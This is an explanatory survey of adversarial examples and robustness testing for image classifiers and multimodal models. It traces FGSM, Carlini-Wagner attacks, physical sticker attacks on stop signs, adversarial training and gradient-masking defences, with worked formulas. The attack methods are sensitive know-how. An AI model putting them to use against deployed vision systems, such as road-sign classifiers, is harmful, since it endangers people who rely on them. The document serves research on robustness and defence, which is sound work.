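# Do the gaps between human and machine vision last? Adversarial examples and other tests, 2013 to 2026

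## What a perceptual gap is and how it is measured

Machine vision is the part of artificial intelligence that works on images, with tasks such as naming the object in a photograph, counting coins on a table, or reading a street sign. Machines now score higher than people on some standard tests, but the same systems fail on images that almost anyone reads correctly at a glance. A perceptual gap is a class of images or visual questions on which people reliably succeed and a machine does not. Researchers have studied these gaps steadily since 2013, when two groups independently found ways to make a classifier make mistakes by altering its input very slightly.

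### From pixels to answers

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, one each for red, green and blue, and they are normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten classes, each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Models usually receive images from ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

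An image classifier is a neural network that takes such a list, x, passes it through many layers of weighted sums, and returns a probability p(c|x) for each class c in a fixed set. The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get the highest probability. Because the set of classes is fixed, a classifier with ten animal and vehicle classes will label a teapot as one of those ten.

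A multimodal model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, and a language model processes those tokens along with the question to produce the answer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) calls current models passive perceivers because the encoder processes the image once and nothing like an eye movement follows, though the model's attention can still shift among the tokens as it reasons. An intermediate design, the dual encoder, processes the image without access to the question. It turns the image and each candidate caption into vectors separately, then picks the caption whose vector best fits the image's.

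This difference affects scoring. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a multimodal model writes sentences, so somebody has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues require an exact match after standardizing capitals and spacing, whereas *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to compare each reply with the reference answer.

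### Three kinds of gap

The gaps differ in where the difficult images come from. With adversarial examples, an attacker searches for a change to an image that makes the model wrong while people still see what they saw before. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as evasion, an attack on a finished model at the time of use rather than tampering with its training data. These attacks test the model's worst case, so their results are weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes on unaltered images.

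A distribution shift test uses images that differ from the training images through blur, noise, an odd viewpoint or a different way of collecting them. Nobody searches for images that fool the model, and the score is an average. The test is fair only if people can still label the images correctly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore uses only shifted test sets whose labels people have thoroughly reviewed, and compares accuracy on them with accuracy on a standard test set. An ideal classifier would then lose little accuracy on the shifted sets.

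In human-easy tasks, the picture can be clean and ordinary, and the difficulty for models comes from what the question requires. Su and colleagues give the example of asking how many eggs three egg trays can hold. Zhang and colleagues ask people and models to follow a rope through its crossings and list the labels along the way. Ordinary people almost always solve such tasks, and they need no training to do so.

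### The perturbation budget and robust accuracy

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog, which would prove nothing. Attack research therefore fixes a perturbation budget, written ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, state the condition formally. For an image x with correct class y, a perturbation δ succeeds if

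arg max p(c | x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The left part means that the most probable class for the altered image is the wrong one, and the right part means that the alteration stays within the size budget. Size usually means the largest change to any single number in the image (the ℓ∞ norm).

The customary budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may change it to anything from 112 to 128, about 3% of the full range in either direction. The attack is powerful because the attacker can do this to all 3,072 numbers at once. For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, so the same red value could move only between 116 and 124. Another convention, the ℓ2 norm, limits the square root of the summed squared changes. RobustBench sets this limit at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker could use the whole limit to change one number by about 127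 steps out of 255, or make small changes to many numbers.

Researchers chose these thresholds so that no permitted change should alter an image's true label. The thresholds are convenient but match human perception only roughly. People also ignore a small rotation or a change of tint, either of which can change many pixel values by far more than 8. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

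Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and an attack then finds a successful perturbation for 400 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90% and measured robust accuracy is 50%. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so published figures count only the failures that attacks have found. A stronger attack could find more, so published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

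A network can have high clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, so comparisons need a common standard. RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, uses a package of four attacks called AutoAttack. The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Outsiders can also submit results from attacks designed for a particular model, and the leaderboard lists the lower accuracy when they succeed.

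Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients. The attacker uses the gradient to work out, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the model's score for the correct class. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeats. NIST's reason for studying white-box attacks is that they show how a system performs in the worst case.

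Outsiders rarely have the weights of a commercial model. A black-box attacker, who works without them, can send the model images and study its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model they have full access to, then tries it on the target. This often works because separately trained models tend to learn partly similar boundaries between classes. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute may have been a poor match for the target.

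### Human baselines

Measuring a gap requires a human score, and human scores are less reliable than the model scores they are compared with. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit.

They then measured how much such details matter. In the main part of their experiment, people answered 960 two-choice questions drawn from ten existing tests. Some saw each image for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. Online participants scored 66.9% when they had 80 milliseconds and saw the question only afterwards, and 81.0% when they had unlimited time and saw the question beforehand. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score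 and 6 beat the second, so whether a model's vision is called "superhuman" can depend on how the people were tested.

Answer format also affects scores. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on 192 of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, mostly because guesses were less likely to be right. Among unhurried viewers who knew the question, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, while the accuracy expected from guessing fell from 50% to about 25%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, those viewers scored roughly 47 before the change and 44 after.

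Screen size can lower human scores for reasons that have little to do with perception. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best. They used a fixed-size display and could not zoom in, so the targets may have been too small to make out. The two scores also come from different selections of items and different answer formats, so the 38-point difference is only a rough guide.

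The people who took the tests vary just as much. In *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, averaged 94.1% on all 388 questions, about a third of them multiple choice and the rest fill-in-the-blank. The comparison with children used only 20 questions, given in one 45-minute class period to 20 children in each of four age groups, all from one school. Zhang and colleagues had three people answer 85 items at their own pace, under the same marking rule as the models, and they scored between 94.1% and 97.6%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. None of these baselines comes close to that standard, but a better sample is unlikely to reverse the order when people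 score 95% and a model scores 20%.

Su and colleagues apply the human standard to each question instead of reporting an average. They include a question only if three annotators, working independently, all answer it correctly. This filter is sensible but loose, because a question that only 80% of people can answer would still pass about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

Some studies instead test whether a model gives the *same* answers as people, including the same mistakes. A model can't score 100% on such a test when people disagree with one another. If 60% of viewers call a blurry shape a cat and 40% call it a dog, no single answer can agree with more than 60% of them. The best score a model could reach given that disagreement is called the noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.4 with people is low compared with a perfect 1.0, but fairly good if the ceiling is 0.5. One common way to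 estimate the ceiling, used in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023), is to correlate each of 30 participants' responses with those of the other 29 and take the mean, which gives a lower bound. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) gets an upper bound by including each person's own answers in the average that predicts them, which makes the prediction slightly too good.

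### Repeated tries

A multimodal model's replies involve some randomness, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Two measures deal with this. The older one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, added pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

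pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A model that is right 95% of the time has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.05⁴, or about 100%, and a pass^4 of 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Su and colleagues report pass@3, which is a lenient measure. A model that was right on only 30% of independent tries would score 66% on pass@3 and 3% on pass^3. For tasks that people get right nearly every time, pass^k seems the more informative comparison, provided people are scored the same way. A person who is right 96% of the time has a pass^4 of about 85%.

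The assumption of independence often fails. A second model might also be right 95% of the time overall, but fail every time on the same 5 questions in every 100 and only on those. Its pass@4 and pass^4 would both be 95%. The measure therefore has to be calculated for each question and then averaged, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) states, because putting the pooled success rate into the formula generally gives a different answer. For a question with c successes in n tries, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k tries from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 6 successes in 8 tries, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

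Real results can differ greatly from what independent attempts would produce. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which is not a vision test, the best model succeeded on 69% of single attempts. If its attempts were independent, its pass^4 would be 23% and its pass@4 would be 99%, but the measured values were 50% and 84%. Much of its failure was concentrated on particular tasks, where more tries did not help. Consistent failure on some tasks and occasional failure on any task can produce the same average accuracy, and only repeated tries can distinguish them.

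### Three senses in which a gap can last

"Models still fail at this" can mean three things, and a gap may close in one sense while staying open in another.

- **Fixed items.** Newer models still fail on the very images and questions that exposed the gap.
- **Fresh items.** Newer models still fail on new examples of the same kind, made or collected by the same procedure.
- **Newly searched items.** Someone who searches against the current model can still find images that it gets wrong and people get right.

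Success on fixed test items is the easiest kind to demonstrate and to fake, because the items may have leaked into the training data. For large models, that data comes from the open web, and outsiders cannot inspect it. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes one check, which is to generate an altered version of a test image so that a different answer is correct. Models that never saw the test do at least as well on the altered version, while a model that memorised the old answer tends to do worse. The check can miss contamination, since a contaminated model sometimes gets both versions right.

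Fresh items guard against memorisation, but it is hard to make them the same kind as the old ones. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. Each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, because the newest models, which had the most tuning behind them, would then have gained least on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder because of small differences in how human workers had selected them. Computer-generated tasks avoid part of this difficulty. For each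 of Zhang and colleagues' 17 task types, a program can generate new examples, with known answers, from a new random seed.

The most demanding standard is to test each model on items found by a new search for its errors. Robust accuracy under white-box attack meets this standard because the attacker starts afresh on every model. People can also do the searching. In *Dynabench* (2021), a platform for language tests, annotators write questions meant to fool the current model, and other people check that the questions are valid. Adversarial filtering takes less effort, because it starts with a pool of existing questions and removes those a model already answers correctly.

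Both methods bias the score. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) objects that filtering can remove whole skills that the model has mastered. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) adds that questions chosen to defeat one model may be unduly hard for others of its type. Su and colleagues' collection fits more than one of the senses. They checked that people could answer the questions, then removed those that models of the time had already mastered. The low scores at release therefore partly reflect this selection and don't estimate how often models fail on everyday images. For every model released afterwards, the same questions are fixed items.

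Finding a new failure also tells us little, since a long enough search will probably turn one up for any system. The effort that the search took is more informative. *Dynabench* predicted that this effort would rise from round to round as models became harder to fool. Rising effort would be a sign that a gap is closing, even while every search still succeeds.

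## 2013 to 2017: small changes that fool classifiers and not people

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet gave the wrong first answer on 40.7% of ImageNet test images, a strong result at the time for a test with a thousand classes. Networks improved quickly. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) described the best ones as near-human at classifying objects, and *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) stated that some outperformed people on ImageNet. Those networks are long obsolete, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but researchers still use the basic attack methods from those years.

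### The discovery

Researchers generally assumed that an accurate network would also be stable. If it labelled a photograph correctly, it should give the same label to a copy that looked identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption and found it false. They named the altered images adversarial examples. (Battista Biggio and colleagues published evasion attacks on machine learning systems in the same year.)

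For an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The loss is small when the network gives l a high probability, and c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. They tried different values of c until they found a small change that still made the network choose l.

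The search succeeded on every network and image tested. In the AlexNet examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

Random changes reduced accuracy far less than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

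More strangely, images built against one network also fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained two networks on the first half and one on the second. They then built adversarial examples against one of the networks trained on the first half and tested them on the other two networks.

| Test images | Error of a network with different layer sizes, same training half | Error of a network with the same layer sizes, other training half |
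|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful perturbation (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations transferred poorly to other networks, presumably because they only just crossed the first network's decision boundary. Slightly larger ones transferred well, even to a network that shared no training images with the first. This suggested that adversarial examples were not just quirks of a single training run.

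Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a randomly chosen number is almost never rational. They also calculated upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but this result doesn't show that they exist.

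### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples because they were too linear. Most researchers at the time thought of deep networks as highly non-linear, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), and it was natural to blame the vulnerability on that.

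Their argument starts with a classifier that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. Its score for an image x is w·x. Adding a perturbation δ gives

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. Each product wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and the full size ε. The best choice is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), which raises the score by

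w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the n weights have a mean absolute value of m, the score shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the sign of every change.

If m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, the shift for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values is 0.01 × 3,072 / 255, or about 0.12. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, it is about 5.9. In a two-class model that converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, the first shift lowers a 95% probability to about 94%, and the second lowers it to about 5%.

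The same arithmetic shows why random noise is weak. If each of the 150,528 values moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel. With all weights of size 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's.

A deep network has no single weight vector, but over a short distance its gradient plays the same role. The fast gradient sign method uses

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

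where J is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the correct class. The attacker moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, all in one step. This takes a single backward pass through the network, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' search needed many.

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network, an advanced type at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This ε is about eight times the 8/255 now customary for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that almost every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank, so people can easily read the altered digits. Their ImageNet demonstration used a much smaller ε of 0.007, but on only one photograph.

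The linear view also suggested why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact end point, networks that learn similar weights should be vulnerable to similar perturbations. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial examples for a maxout network to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Agreement fell to 54.3% with a radial basis function network in place of the linear classifier. This kind of network is much less linear and responds strongly only near stored patterns.

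Tanay and Griffin objected to the step from small images to large ones. The calculation above uses a mean weight of 0.01 for both sizes. But if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the ordinary score w·x grows too, and the attacker's shift is no larger relative to it. If training shrinks the weights to keep scores in the same range, the attacker's shift shrinks with them.

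Researchers tested whether having more inputs makes a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making either one misclassify 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images had more than fifty times as many pixels. Enlarging the digits added little new detail, so the test was more about resolution than about richer images. It does show that adding inputs isn't enough by itself to make a classifier easier to fool.

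Linearity isn't enough to cause adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin made two artificial classes of images, both with random noise on the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The noise didn't affect the answers of a linear classifier trained on these images. Only shifting the right half from black towards white, or the reverse, could change its answer, and people would also see that as a change of class. They proposed instead that a classifier's boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Such a tilt changes few answers on ordinary images but brings the boundary very close to them.

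*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear premise on deep networks. It found that an image and its attacked version lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The fast gradient sign method works, but the linear explanation that led to it is at best incomplete. Researchers have since proposed several other explanations.

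### Images that mean nothing to people

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the opposite kind of mistake. Their "fooling images" are patterns that people can't recognise but that a network labels with high confidence, whereas an adversarial example starts from a picture of something. A classifier with a fixed set of classes can't avoid giving such a pattern some wrong label, but it could still spread its probability over many classes. The networks often put most of it on one class instead.

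An evolutionary algorithm produced the images. It altered images at random, showed them to the network, and kept any image that scored higher for some class than the previous best for that class. On MNIST, it took fewer than 50 rounds to produce unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

Networks trained on ImageNet were harder to fool. When the program altered pixels independently, the images looked like television static, and median confidence across the thousand classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. When the program instead evolved formulas that generate regular patterns, median confidence rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contained fragments of the right object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks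 had learned features that distinguish one class from another, but little about how the parts of an object fit together.

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that no evolution was needed. They fed random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. They also attributed this to linearity, since a linear score becomes more extreme the further an input lies from the training data.

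Nguyen and colleagues retrained the networks with the fooling images as a separate class, then evolved new images. On MNIST, fifteen rounds brought no improvement. On ImageNet, one round cut median confidence in the evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the new network had partly learned to detect the program's style of pattern. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the fooling class.

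### Carlini and Wagner against defensive distillation

The most promising early defence was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. It alters the last step of a classifier, which turns raw scores z into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp(z_c / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The temperature T is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network classifies images at T = 1.

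Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the fast gradient sign method, at ε = 0.3, succeeded on 88% of MNIST images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at a temperature of 100.

In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified an existing attack and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), explained why most older attacks had failed. A network trained at T = 100 learns raw scores about 100 times larger than usual. When it runs at T = 1, the probability of its chosen class is almost exactly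 1, and the gradient is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving those attacks with no gradient to follow. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation shrank gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and had offered this as the reason the defence worked.

Carlini and Wagner's new attack avoids the problem by working on the raw scores. For a target class t, it searches for a small perturbation that also reduces

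max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ).

The inner part is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, so it becomes negative once the target leads. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attacker wants. Three versions of the attack, each using a different measure of perturbation size, reached every target tried on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For a randomly chosen target, the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.76 on an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.60 and 0.33. The defence therefore forced the attacker to make changes about a quarter larger on MNIST and about four-fifths larger on CIFAR-10, but it did not stop the attack on either.

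They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They built adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST network and raised κ until that network was very confident in its wrong answers. At κ = 40, essentially all these images fooled the distilled network too.

### From the screen to the street

All these attacks fed exact pixel values to the network. An attacker in the physical world can't do that, because the image is printed and then photographed in changing light before it reaches the network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether the attacks would still work. They printed clean and attacked ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, cropped the photos automatically and gave them to the Inception v3 classifier. Each condition used 102 randomly chosen images.

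With the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16/255, accuracy was 79.8% on photographs of the clean prints and 36.4% on photographs of the attacked ones. Printing and photographing the images hardly weakened this attack, since accuracy on the original attacked files was 36.3%. The process did much more to weaken a subtler attack that took many small steps. Accuracy under that attack was only 1% on the files but 60% on the photographs.

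*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with newer equipment. Simple attacks did worse than before because printing destroyed their effect. Attacks that accounted for the printer and camera when computing the changes to the image often reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

A driver, unlike Kurakin's camera, sees a sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this removed most of the danger. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Their main target was YOLO, a detector, which must find objects in a scene as well as name them. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. From 1.5 metres, the attack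 had almost no effect, with detection rates of 28% and 27%.

The evidence was weaker than the title suggested. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the clean signs as well, so an attack could do little further harm. Against a separate sign classifier, one of the attacks worked better from further away. More importantly, none of the attacks was designed to work from several positions. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could build an example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

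The answer came within months. Instead of minimising the loss for one image, an attacker can minimise its average over many views:

minimise over δ: E_v[J(f(v(x + δ)), t)],

where each v is a possible view, with its own distance, angle or lighting, and t is the label the attacker wants. Anish Athalye and colleagues used computer-generated views in this way and then 3D-printed the results. Their best-known object is a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Changing viewpoints alone were therefore no protection, at least for a classifier and a small object.

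Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, extended the idea to full-sized road signs. They combined real photographs with simulated changes of view, confined the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. They attacked a classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of American road sign, which had 91% accuracy on test images. They wanted it to label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

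The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A printed poster covering the whole sign and a set of black and white stickers on a real sign both succeeded from all 15 positions. Stickers resembling graffiti succeeded from 10. They then filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in all the frames and the black and white stickers in 84.8%. On a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the video frames.

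These perturbations were plainly visible and far exceeded budgets such as 8/255, but they count as adversarial examples because people still read the sign as a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each image by hand before classifying it. With less careful, partly random cropping, the attack's success rate against the first classifier fell to about 70%, though the classifier still failed to label the sign "stop" in about 90% of cases.

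Cropping mattered because a car's software has to find the sign itself. In October 2017 Lu's group replied with a paper whose title gave its finding, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) presented their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. It fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and worked with physical objects too, although it needed large perturbations. All three had been among the four people who saw no need to worry in July. None of these experiments tested a complete self-driving car, which can combine many frames before it acts. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still treat the attacks as a serious risk to such vehicles.

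### What researchers expected of defences

Much of the early work treated the weakness as a defect that better training might repair. Szegedy and colleagues suggested mixing adversarial examples into the training data, and a small MNIST network trained that way made fewer mistakes on ordinary digits as well. Goodfellow and colleagues, who called the discovery of the flaw an opportunity to fix it, used their own version of this adversarial training to cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The lower figure covered only their own one-step attack, so it was an optimistic estimate of robustness. They also hoped better optimisation methods would eventually make it practical to train less linear networks, which they expected to be harder to fool.

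Nguyen and colleagues thought that larger datasets with more classes might make classifiers harder to fool. They thought generative models might also help, because these learn what natural images look like and could flag inputs that don't resemble them. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried one generative model on MNIST, and it misclassified 97.5% of the digits altered to fool it. Tanay and Griffin expected stronger regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions during training, to prevent the worst cases, but their evidence came from linear classifiers.

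Carlini and Wagner called robust defence an open problem and asked anyone proposing a defence to run two tests, both of which defensive distillation had failed. The first is to attack the protected network directly with the strongest method available. The second is to show that high-confidence adversarial examples built on an unprotected network don't transfer to the protected one.

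## 2017 to 2026: training against attacks and the limits it has met

In June 2017 Aleksander Madry and four colleagues at MIT published a stronger form of adversarial training, the defence that most robust image classifiers still rely on. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on images from a one-step attack, which left networks open to attacks with more steps. Madry's group attacked each training image in many small steps, so that the network trained on something close to the most damaging change allowed within a set limit.

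### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss on the training images low. Madry's group looked for weights that keep the average *worst-case* loss low:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network, L is the loss, and E is the average over training images x with correct labels y. The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most (the maximum inside the brackets), and the defender chooses the network's parameters θ to make the average of that worst-case loss as small as possible (the minimum outside).

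Training alternates between the two. For each image, the program first picks a random perturbation within the budget and then improves it by projected gradient descent, or PGD:

δₜ = clip(δₜ₋₁ + α·sign(∇L(f_θ(x + δₜ₋₁), y)), −ε, ε).

This is the fast gradient sign method repeated with a small step size α, and the clip function keeps every change within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 and the random start moves it to 123. If higher values keep raising the loss, the next three steps take it to 125, 127 and then 128, the highest value the budget allows.

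The program then holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on them. It builds new attacks for the next batch because the network has changed. An older theorem by John Danskin justifies this procedure if δ is the worst perturbation, because the direction that lowers the loss at δ then also lowers the worst-case loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Madry's group restarted it from many random points and kept reaching similar losses, which suggested that gradient methods would rarely find a much worse perturbation.

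Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87% of clean images correctly and about 46% of attacked ones. Years of stronger attacks have lowered its accuracy on attacked images only slightly, and RobustBench now lists it as 44.04%.

The method requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Single-step training takes much less, and a small network trained that way in 2020 reached a robust accuracy of 43.2%. But single-step training can fail abruptly, when a network learns to resist the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to longer ones. An earlier single-step method probably failed this way in one comparison in *SORA* (2026), on microscope images of tissue. It ended with a robust accuracy of 1.9% at 8/255, while SORA's new single-step method reached 35.5%. On a 100-class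 subset of ImageNet, the new method reached only 18.6% at the same perturbation size.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences appeared in these years, and most of them failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine from papers just accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Madry's adversarial training, also among the nine, held up.

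Researchers call this fault gradient masking, and defensive distillation had suffered from a version of it. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But adversarial examples still exist, because a larger change within the budget can move many pixels across a rounding boundary.

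Athalye and colleagues got around such steps by running the defence as designed when computing the network's answer, but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. A rounded image looks much like the original, so the gradient still points in roughly the right direction. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye's group had averaged over viewpoints to make its turtle.

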